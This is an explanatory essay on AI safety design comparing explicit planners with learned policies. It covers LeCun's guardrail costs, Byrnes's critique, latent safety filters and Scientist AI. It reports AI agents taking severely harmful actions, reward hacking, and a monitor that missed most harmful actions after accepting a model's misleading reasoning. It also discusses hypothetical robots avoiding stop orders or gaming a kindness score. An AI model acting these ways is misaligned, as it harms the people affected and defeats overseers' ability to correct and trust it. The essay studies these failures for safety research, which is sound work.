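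Training also mattered, although Anthropic found no single root cause. It mainly suspects reward hacking, which models can learn from training tasks that mistakenly reward cheating. In a simulated attack scenario, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. Anthropic had also trained Claude Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

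In simulations based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exact rates are uncertain, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved correctly believed their surroundings were fake. But all three are language-model agents without an explicit planner, so systems of the same form can behave very differently.

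The incidents show that leaving out the planner is not enough to make an agent safe. Nobody ran an agent with an explicit planner through the same exercises, so the incidents don't show whether it would have behaved better or worse.

### Extreme plans or unreadable goals?

The case against explicit search is that it can find extreme plans that never appeared in training, while a policy tends to repeat what training reinforced. In Bakshi and Bose's experiment, a cloned policy opened the drawer every time and hard search often failed. This seems to support the argument, but the policy had never optimized the flawed scorer, so the experiment did not compare a planner with a policy trained on the same objective. The Sokoban networks also weaken the contrast between search and policies, because they form new plans for new puzzles and do better with extra time to compute.

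The opposing argument is that hidden search is worse because nobody can read or replace its goal. Language-model agents do write out much of their reasoning, but this can mislead the reader. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the record of Claude Mythos 5's incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. Without the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

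Changing what an agent without an explicit planner pursues is also unreliable. Anthropic replayed the incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An explicit planner, by contrast, gives a fixed cost term the same weight at every step. Bush and colleagues did redirect their Sokoban agent, but they edited its plan rather than its goal, and they had to repeat part of the edit at every step.

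Trained policies can also learn about the process that grades them. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible reward hacking only in language models that had also developed a measurable ability to predict the evaluator. Designers can check much more easily whether a world model represents the scorer when the system has an explicit planner. Bakshi and Bose's simulator, for example, did not represent the scorer.

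Explicit planners are easier to inspect and correct only to the extent that people can understand their predictions and objectives. This advantage shrinks when some of the planner's parts, such as a learned critic, are as hard to understand as a policy.

### Does only the amount of optimization matter?

A third view is that a flawed objective does damage in proportion to how hard something optimizes it, whether through search or training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) came closest to testing this directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model's responses against the smaller reward models, either by best-of-$n$ selection, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, or by reinforcement learning,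 which trains the language model to give higher-scoring responses.

With both methods, the true score, as judged by the large model, first rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original model using $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' responses. The true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

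where each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The methods look similar or different depending on how one measures the amount of optimization. At the same learned score, their true scores were similar, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak true score. At the same distance $d$, the methods looked very different, because reinforcement learning had to move the model much further to produce either the improvement or the damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that this distance is a poor way to compare methods. The claim that only the amount of optimization matters is therefore hard to test until researchers agree on how to measure that amount.

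Distance predicts the effect of search better within a single planner. In each of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, the change in true return from search lay near a curve with the same shape as the one for best-of-$n$. Two rules for weighting plans gave similar returns when they moved the weights the same distance from equal, and one rule did less damage mainly because it moved them less.

Best-of-$n$ is only a rough substitute for an explicit planner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a search for high-reward responses, but best-of-$n$ compares finished responses and uses no world model to predict their consequences. It therefore can't exploit a world model's errors the way the planners on Wall did. A policy trained inside a world model can still learn to exploit those errors, which is one reason to doubt that moving the search from deployment to training removes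 the danger. The theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues concerns how a world model ranks policies, so it applies however the agent arrives at its policy.

No published experiment appears to compare a world-model planner with a trained policy on the same flawed objective. Rahtz and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in a 3D arena, but the planner used a scorer trained on human feedback, while the policy used a reward it could tamper with. A fairer test would give both agents the same scorer and world model, then compare their true returns at equal predicted scores. It would also need situations absent from the policy's training, where a planner can search for new ways to exploit the scorer but a policy may not be able to.

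## Would hardwired guardrail costs make a planner safe?

Yann LeCun believes that designers can make an explicit planner safe by building in cost terms that nothing can change. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs AMI Labs, which develops world models. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed the design he later called *objective-driven AI*. Its unchangeable terms, called *guardrail costs*, are meant to rule out harmful plans whatever the agent's task. For example, if every delivery robot had a fixed cost for breaking things, forgetting to mention the vase would matter less.

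### The modules and the total cost

LeCun's agent has six modules:

- *Perception* turns sensor data into an estimate of the present state.
- The *world model* fills in what the sensors missed and predicts where a sequence of actions would lead.
- The *actor* proposes action sequences and searches for the one with the lowest cost.
- The *cost module* gives each state a number that represents the agent's "discomfort".
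- *Short-term memory* stores states together with their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The cost module has a fixed part and a trainable part. The fixed part, the *intrinsic cost*, measures immediate discomfort. For a robot, this could include a low battery, dangerous heat or too much force on an arm. LeCun suggests that it could also include social drives, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The trainable part is a critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. The cost of a state is

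$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are the intrinsic terms, the $TC_j$ are the critic's terms, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights. Like the planners described earlier, the agent minimizes the sum of these costs over a rollout, $\sum_t C(\hat s_t)$.

To train the critic, the agent retrieves an earlier state $s_\tau$ from memory, along with the intrinsic cost that followed $\delta$ steps later. The simplest form of training minimizes

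$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the delivery robot remembers speeding towards a vase and, two seconds later, incurring a cost of 30. The critic learns to give a high cost to the moment before the crash, so the planner can avoid the crash even when its rollout ends too early to include it. The remembered states can be imagined ones, so the robot can learn this without breaking vases. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. On that reading, much of what people teach the agent would be in the critic, which can change.

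In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost by purpose. A *task objective* measures how far the agent ends up from its goal, while guardrail objectives score every state along the way:

$$c_{\text{task}}(\hat s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{\text{guard}}(\hat s_t).$$

Hardwired guardrail costs would fix one weakness of V-JEPA 2's goal-image cost, which doesn't penalize damage that doesn't show in the final state. The guardrails also apply at every level of a plan. When an agent plans a trip from New York to Paris, they cover both the choice of flight and the walk down to the street to find a taxi.

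### LeCun's argument for safety

The argument is that such an agent can act only by minimizing its costs, so a fixed cost term influences every plan it makes, and designers don't have to foresee each situation. A rule for a specific situation can fail when conditions change, but an agent with an objective can look for a new way to satisfy it. LeCun adds that the intrinsic cost must not be modifiable by learning or from outside, or the agent's behaviour could drift.

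LeCun contrasts guardrail costs with further training on examples of good answers, which developers use to make language models safer. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that such examples cover the common questions but always leave a long tail of others. A guardrail cost would apply to an unusual plan in the same way as to an ordinary one.

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, urged researchers to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. His two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He also wanted many simpler ones, such as not running people over. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing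 instincts* gives another example, not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Hinton disagrees with LeCun about submission because he thinks trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work.

LeCun compares guardrails to the instincts that lead parents to care for their young. He notes that, as a side effect, people and many animals also protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This side effect is pleasant, but it shows that a cue such as cuteness can trigger a hardwired drive in cases unrelated to why the drive evolved.

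He also rejects the idea that intelligent machines will want to take over, arguing in the Harvard lecture that intelligence isn't linked to a desire to dominate, even among people. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a desire, as when the delivery robot locked the hallway door to save an expected 7 seconds.

LeCun proposed getting the objectives right by trial and error in *sandboxes*, test environments cut off from the outside world. He compared the work to lawmaking, which already sets objectives for people and for "superhuman entities", presumably organizations. Legislators often close a loophole after someone has used it. Designers could likewise correct an objective after a planner breaks a vase, but not after a harm that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

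### Penalties that a planner can outweigh

In LeCun's 2022 formula, every guardrail is one term in a sum, so a large enough reduction in other terms can outweigh it. A *constraint* instead removes forbidden plans before the planner compares costs. In the delivery robot example, each second again adds 1 to the cost, and driving straight through the vase takes 12 seconds.

| Situation | Penalty of 30 for breaking the vase | Constraint against breaking the vase |
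|---|---|---|
| A safe detour takes 20 seconds | Takes the detour (20 against 42) | Takes the detour |
| The only safe route takes 50 seconds | Breaks the vase (42 against 50) | Takes the 50-second route |
| A 12-second route has a 10% chance of breaking the vase, and a safe one takes 20 | Takes the risk (15 against 20) | Depends on how much risk the constraint allows |
| Every route breaks the vase | Breaks the vase, unless waiting costs less | Has no permitted plan, so it needs a safe default such as stopping |

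Designers could set a very large penalty, such as 1,000,000. The robot would then take the 50-second route, but it would also accept a delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the vase. A strict constraint has a similar problem. Almost every plan carries some risk, so a robot that allowed none might never move. If the constraint allows a 1% risk per delivery and the robot uses all of it, the chance of at least one broken vase in 100 deliveries is 63%.

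LeCun's wording fits both versions. The 2022 paper adds the terms together, while his 2025 post described agents that pursue their objectives "subject to guardrails", and "subject to" is how mathematicians introduce constraints. The choice matters most when guardrails conflict. If the robot's owner orders it to ram a visitor, obeying would satisfy the submission guardrail but violate the empathy guardrail. With penalties, the robot's choice would depend on their weights, whereas constraints against both disobeying and causing pain would leave it with no permitted plan.

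Changing the weights can also bypass the fixed terms. In the 2022 design, the configurator sets the weights so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. Suppose it lowers the weight of the vase term from 1 to 0.2 during an urgent delivery. The penalty falls from 30 to 6, which brings the total cost of driving through the vase to 18. The robot then chooses that over the 20-second detour, even though the term itself hasn't changed. Designers could prevent this by fixing the weights of the guardrails too.

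Some actions would bypass the costs. LeCun's agent can act in two ways. In *Mode-2* it plans with the world model and the cost module. In *Mode-1* a policy maps the present state directly to an action without using either. Because planning is slow, the agent trains the policy to copy the planner, so the guardrails influence the policy only through the planner's examples. If those examples came from empty hallways, the policy might drive into a vase that the planner would have avoided. The claim that the agent can act only by minimizing its costs therefore holds only in Mode-2.

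People can also remove guardrails. LeCun wants AI platforms to be open source, with shared guardrail objectives. Even if neither training nor the agent can change a guardrail, anyone with the code could delete it, because the design makes objectives easy to replace.

Penalties and constraints both apply to predicted states, so neither protects against a wrong prediction. LeCun's lecture lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, along with learning the cost modules.

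### Byrnes's critique

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines the intrinsic cost in detail. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI. But someone would have to work out exactly what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and he argues that nobody knows what it should be.

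He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun suggests. If hunger means a low battery, a robot that expects people to refuse to recharge it could reduce its future cost by finding a way to recharge without their permission. If people might cause it pain, or fail to give it anything new to explore, it has similar reasons to gain control over its situation.

Leaving these drives out would not be enough. Byrnes thinks that curiosity may be essential for the AI to work, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give the AI a reason to gain control. Treating the AI well would not be enough either. He points out that sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and that treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind.

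Describing curiosity in his later conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that when an agent is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action and learn from the result, as babies do when they throw toys from a highchair. A curiosity term would therefore push the planner towards situations where a guardrail is least reliable, because the guardrail would be scoring predictions that the agent has reason to doubt.

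Byrnes then asks how designers could write a term for kindness. LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases, such as "perceiving joy in nearby humans", so Byrnes had to guess the details. In his version, people watch videos from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings and combines them into a score, with pain counting against the robot. The designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

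A robot could get an almost perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them morphine and heroin until they deliriously thanked it. The people would be close by, joyful, full of praise and free of pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the robot to avoid everything of this kind, though he doesn't claim that it would necessarily do this.

A guardrail term for submission to humans is also hard to write. Suppose the delivery robot gets a penalty of 1,000 whenever it disobeys an order to stop. It will obey any order it hears, but it can still avoid the penalty by locking the hallway door so that nobody comes in to give an order. Designers could add a penalty for locking doors, but the planner might then choose a route where it meets nobody.

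The last part of the critique is that both the frozen network and the critic have to generalize. The network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything in the agent's memory. The agent's search will tend to find the errors in both.

In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI discovers that it likes watching films of happy people because they raise its kindness score. It starts editing its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score even further. This seems harmless until people want to switch the film off, which would lower the score. An AI that can invent new technology can also take unprecedented actions, and its search will favour any whose cost the critic badly underestimates.

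Bakshi and Bose's planner exploited its scorers in this way even on familiar simulated tasks. Byrnes thinks penalizing unfamiliar plans is a promising start, but the obvious ways to do this would also stop the AI from learning or inventing anything.

He argues that researchers should solve this problem before they develop the rest of the design. Otherwise they could learn how to build a capable AI that is indifferent to people before anyone knows how to build one that cares about them. Kind people exist, which suggests that a solution is possible, but human kindness may depend on growing up with a human body in a human community, which developers could not easily reproduce.

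### Replies and a modified design

One commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not pixels, which LeCun's paper supports. An odd texture might then affect the cost less, since a good latent state could represent "a film of a happy person" differently from "a happy person".

Byrnes agreed that the kindness network might generalize better, but expected both problems to remain. He also thought labelling would become harder, because labellers can't easily tell what a latent state represents. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, for example, labellers would want to assign a low cost if the state represents the comfort and a high cost if it represents the distress. The latent states may also change as the world model learns, while the cost function that takes them as input stays fixed.

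Another commenter suggested taking a network that had learned to predict video and training a small classifier on its internal representations to recognize human feelings. Byrnes replied that he had assumed developers would use standard methods like this. They could improve the classifier, but he didn't consider that step the hard part.

Roman Leventov, who had commented on drafts of the critique, proposed adding an "altruism controller" to the design. It tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms, such as people's happiness, and how much from practical ones, such as battery charge. The normal balance depends on the kind of plan. Practical terms may dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to find a knife, but its plan for the whole day should depend mostly on how people will feel at the end of it. If practical terms dominate a day's plan, or the situation is entirely new, the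 controller makes the agent plan again at a higher level or adjusts the actor.

This could catch a robot that spends its day securing a power supply. The heroin plan scores well on the social terms, so the balance of terms would not catch it, but the check for new situations might. Leventov acknowledged that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that a robot might tamper with it or with the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost.

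Leventov also suggested training parts of the critic to check plans against disciplines such as ethics, psychology and physics. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinion of those disciplines counted. Leventov also thought some conflict between social and selfish motives might be useful, since a totally obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

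He saw immutability as a matter of degree, and recommended slowing the world model's learning so that the critic, interpretability tools and people's understanding could keep up. He suggested that the model's most abstract levels should change little over any five-year period. This would make a fixed cost more reliable, but the agent would adapt slowly to new discoveries.

Even Byrnes sees some value in the separation. When another commenter asked how this problem differed from alignment in general, he answered that designers would at least know which data structure is the world model, which is the critic, and how each one changes. That would give them more ways to intervene, even if both are "a big mess" of numbers inside. The commenter doubted that the labels would stay accurate, because an actor or critic could develop its own specialized world model, and values could end up in the main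 one.

### AMI Labs and the proposal in 2026

Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs because he considers large language models a dead end. The AMI Labs website promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but it doesn't describe any guardrails or explain how to choose them. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president of world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

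The company's planned uses may be easier to make safe than a general-purpose agent. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that the company is building world models for industry. Engineers at a chemical plant can list many of the dangerous states in advance, and they can set limits on temperature or pressure without having to define kindness.

LeCun is still not worried about more general systems. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he discussed recent incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

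He repeated the broader point in Seoul on October 12, according to the Korean-language article *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park Ji-eun, 2026). He said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, and that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. In the Harvard lecture two years earlier, he had argued that such models were not controllable and that only a major redesign could fix them.

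Anthropic's investigation of its own four incidents partly supports LeCun on isolation, but it also found biased reasoning, which better sandboxes would not correct. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while doing exactly what it was asked to do, its task objective was not enough to keep it safe. LeCun's guardrails are meant for that situation. His plan for getting the guardrails right also relies on sandboxes, so sandbox leaks would matter for objective-driven AI too. The incidents don't test his design, because none of Anthropic's agents was an explicit planner.

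Neither LeCun nor AMI Labs appears to have published a working guardrail, or a test of one, for open-ended harms such as manipulating people or gaining power over them. Submission and empathy have been described only in words. The kitchen knife rule is much closer to something an engineer could write, because a robot can measure its arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person. Experiments with constrained planners have so far mostly used measurable limits like these.

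## How well do cost limits work in planners built so far?

The closest tests of LeCun's guardrail proposal so far use robots that must keep a safety cost within a limit while doing a task. A learned world model predicts states, and a trained network estimates whether they are dangerous. Designers have enforced the limit by adjusting a penalty until the robot stays within it, discarding plans whose predicted cost exceeds it, or overriding single actions just before a failure becomes unavoidable.

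### Penalties and budgets

With an adjustable penalty, the agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times its safety cost. Training raises $\lambda$ when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent stays under. In a simple form, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\mu\,(C-b)\big),$$

where $C$ is the recent cost, $b$ is the budget and $\mu$ sets the size of each change.

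Suppose the delivery robot saves 8 seconds by driving through the vase, so it takes the detour only when $\lambda$ is at least 8. Its budget is 0.1 broken vases per delivery, $\mu$ is 5, and $\lambda$ starts at 0. The robot breaks a vase on each of its first two deliveries, which raises $\lambda$ to 4.5 and then to 9. It then takes the detour, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per delivery. When $\lambda$ drops below 8, the robot breaks another vase. From then on, it breaks one vase in every ten deliveries. Training changes a real policy more gradually, but a budget above zero still permits some harm.

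Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, used an adjustable penalty to train a policy inside a world model. They also built a planner that discards plans during its search. It uses the cross-entropy method, with six rounds of 500 plans that are each 15 actions long, and ranks the plans in every round in two steps:

1. A learned cost model scores the danger in each predicted state. The planner scales the total up to the length of a full episode.
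2. If enough plans are within the budget, the planner discards the others and ranks the remaining ones by predicted reward. If too few are, it ranks all the plans by predicted cost, lowest first.

The main tests were five simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach places, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. Some obstacles were vases, which added to the cost if the robot touched or moved them. The budget was 2 per episode of 1,000 steps, far below the usual 25. At that budget, a plan passes only if its predicted cost over 15 steps is below about 0.03. The researchers did not set the budget to zero because the cost model gives small positive costs even to safe states, so a zero budget might have ruled out every plan.

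The policy trained with the adjustable penalty earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent of the same kind, with 94.3% less cost. On a separate racing task, its skidding cost was 0.04, compared with 580 for an agent with no cost limit, and its reward was less than 2% lower. On a harder course with barriers, its cost was 0.43 compared with 56, but its reward was about a fifth lower.

These figures are for a policy that doesn't search when it acts. The planner earned more reward than the policy when obstacles moved, but had trouble finding the best way to push a box. Both learned about danger by encountering it in simulation. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct camera images, the policy's cost no longer fell.

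### Overriding an action in time

A safety filter works outside the task objective. It checks each action before the robot executes it, whether the action comes from a planner, a policy or a human operator. A large enough saving in time can outweigh a penalty in the objective, but it has no effect on a filter that checks only for safety.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter on a latent state. They first trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent state $z$ shows a failure, such as a spill. But by the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. They therefore trained a second function to estimate the worst score the robot will reach if it does its best from now on:

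$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 while a vase stands and −1 once it has fallen. If the robot is moving so fast that every action ends in a collision, $V$ is −1 even while the vase is still standing. If braking would save the vase, $V$ is 1.

Before the robot acts, the world model predicts the next latent state. If $V$ is above a small threshold there, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action it estimates to be safest. The researchers trained $V$ inside the world model, so the robot didn't have to cause more failures to learn it.

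In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, and the simulator labelled a failure whenever a block tipped far enough. A real arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and the researchers labelled the spills by hand. To get a task policy that would often fail, they trained it on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.

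The filter still worked with a different tablecloth and with Skittles bags of other colours. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags but the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

### Unfamiliar and mistaken predictions

A world model that has seen few failures may predict that a dangerous action will turn out well. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the model predicted that a car driving into a forbidden area would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. The paper's filter adds several small networks that each predict the next latent state. If their predictions disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the action as a failure, even though nobody has labelled it as one.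 The researchers set the threshold on held-out recordings so that disagreement about familiar actions would rarely exceed it.

The filter was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, and on a real arm playing Jenga. The Jenga recordings included 90 failures. The table shows how often robots failed in each study.

| Test | No filter | Original filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
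|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block from between two others (50 simulated runs) | 36% | 20% | Not tested |
| Lifting a bag of Skittles (15 real runs) | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
| Pulling out the middle block (1,000 simulated starts) | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| The same task with varied size, weight and friction | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Replaying 50 Jenga moves that had toppled the tower | 100% | 82% | 8% |

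With a different task policy for the middle block, the original filter raised failures from 44% to 51%, while the newer one reduced them to 15%. But the newer filter was also more cautious, which left more tasks unfinished. With the first policy, it overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. It checks a wider range of states around the next prediction when recent errors are larger, and evaluates the action by the lowest $V$ in that range.

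In one simulated test, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The original filter intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to recover, while the new one intervened in time. In 480 runs, a real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one. Cao and Bansal note that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It becomes more cautious only after observing an error, so it can't prevent an accident that is itself the first error.

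### When 2% is too many

A filter's error rate depends on its training data. In a test with a simulated car and a round obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. After training on 2,000 recordings of random driving, their filter classified 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. Seo and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 recordings of careful driving and only 50 of random driving. The original filter then missed 30% of unsafe states, and the uncertainty-aware one missed 5%.

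Designers can set the error rate more directly by calibrating the filter's threshold on known hazards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian did this for a simulated ball in a maze with one movable block (*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, 2026). They ranked 598 held-out hazards by the filter's danger score and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. If new hazards come from the same source as the held-out ones, the filter should miss at most 2% of them on average.

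A filter that used the planner's own latent state missed 1.8% of all hazards, as intended. But it missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by a block that was visible in the camera images but not retained in the latent state. In each of 600 pairs of scenes built for the test, moving the block made a safe action dangerous, but the filter gave the same answer for both scenes.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little, reducing missed block hazards to 11.6%. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced them to 2.9%, and its filter refused 16% of safe actions instead of 30%. The separate encoder's better results are a problem for any guardrail that scores the planner's latent state, as LeCun's would.

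Even a 2% miss rate can be too high for an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions and proposes a dangerous action in 100 of them. If misses are independent, the filter will accept 2 dangerous actions on average and has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. If all 100 hazards are caused by a vase missing from the latent state, a filter with a 15.3% miss rate would accept about 15. For a filter with independent misses to have only a 1% chance of accepting any of the 100, it could miss only about 1 hazard in 10,000.

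Violations of a cost limit may cluster in time. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, about two thirds of violations at the larger safety margins happened in the first 300 steps of an episode. The average violation rate may therefore be too high an estimate for a robot that has got past the start of a task, and too low for one that keeps starting new tasks.

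### Searching for the misses

The 2% figure describes hazards that arise from random actions, but a planner doesn't choose at random. Suppose it considers 300 plans, and 100 of them would break the vase but are faster than any safe detour. The planner discards every plan that a classifier flags as dangerous, but the classifier misses 2% of dangerous plans. If its errors are independent, at least one dangerous plan passes 87% of the time, and the planner chooses one because it is faster than the safe plans.

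If the planner chooses a plan first and a filter checks only that plan, the filter accepts a dangerous plan 2% of the time. This favors keeping the filter outside the search. The advantage shrinks if the robot replans after each refusal, since 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting a dangerous plan accepted.

Similar plans often share the same error, so the planner has fewer independent chances to find a miss than these figures assume. Searching longer can still make the problem worse, as *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* found with prediction errors. SafeDreamer's planner is especially vulnerable when few plans meet the budget, because it then searches for plans with the lowest predicted cost, which favours those whose danger the cost model underestimates.

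Mootz and colleagues also tested their filters on actions from a cross-entropy planner that did not account for the filter. Without a filter, 48% of 150 episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. The filter with a separate encoder reduced this to 7%, and the ball still reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same share as without a filter. The filter that used the planner's latent state reduced collisions to 4%, but the ball reached only 39% of the reachable goals. These results are encouraging, but the 2% guarantee doesn't cover the actions the planner chooses, and the researchers leave that extension to future work.

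### Harms that are hard to label

In all these tests, the designers knew in advance what they wanted to prevent. They had examples of collisions, spills or falling objects, and the harm followed soon after the action. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' examples, the blocks had fallen 14 steps after the filter first detected that they would. The robots could also collect examples of failure easily. The recordings for the task with the globe and the vase included 1,286 failed attempts, which would be unacceptable if each one did serious harm.

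Deception is harder to label. People labelling examples for a filter meant to stop an AI assistant from misleading its owner will label successful lies as honest. A classifier trained on those labels will repeat their mistakes, as a reporter trained on mislabelled cases would. Calibration would not reveal the mistakes, because the held-out examples would have the same wrong labels. Mootz and colleagues needed the simulator's record of where the block was to discover that their filter missed 15.3% of block hazards.

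A safe fallback is also harder to find. The ball in the maze can brake and a robot arm can move away from a vase, but an assistant that stops talking after misleading its owner leaves the false belief in place. If the harm comes months later, $V$ gives no warning unless the world model connects that harm to the original action.

The uncertainty-aware filter may transfer better because it doesn't need an example of every harm. In a version of the car test whose recordings contained no failures, it scored 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original filter scored 0.5. It could therefore stop an agent from trying an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. It would be less useful against ordinary lies because they are common in the text that language models learn from. Checking for prediction errors might not help either, since an agent that successfully deceives someone may have predicted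 that person's reaction correctly.

None of the five studies tried to prevent deception, manipulation or gaining power, and none gave the agent a way to tamper with its filter. Researchers could start testing for these failures in artificial tasks where they know the truth, such as the small programs Roger and colleagues used to study measurement tampering. They could train a filter on the tampering people notice, let a planner search for plans that pass the filter, and count how many of those plans tamper in ways people miss.

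## Can a world model be used for safety without giving it goals?

Mootz and colleagues' maze filter worked better with its own encoder than with the planner's latent state. A more thorough separation would base the safety check on a world model that no planner uses. Such a model would predict, for example, whether a vase will break if the robot drives straight ahead, but it would never pick a route. Karnofsky's tool AI was an early version of this idea. Two newer proposals are Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability of harm, and Guaranteed Safe AI, which would seek a mathematical guarantee against it.

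### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The paper proposes Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and could affect the world only through its answers.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data and gives each one a probability. A theory starts out 1,024 times less likely for every ten extra bits of length, and it gains probability by predicting the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose a theory with a probability of 90% predicts that a vase will survive a bump, and another with 10% predicts that it will break. The inference machine would report a 10% chance of breakage, while an agent that relied on only the most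 likely theory would treat the bump as safe.

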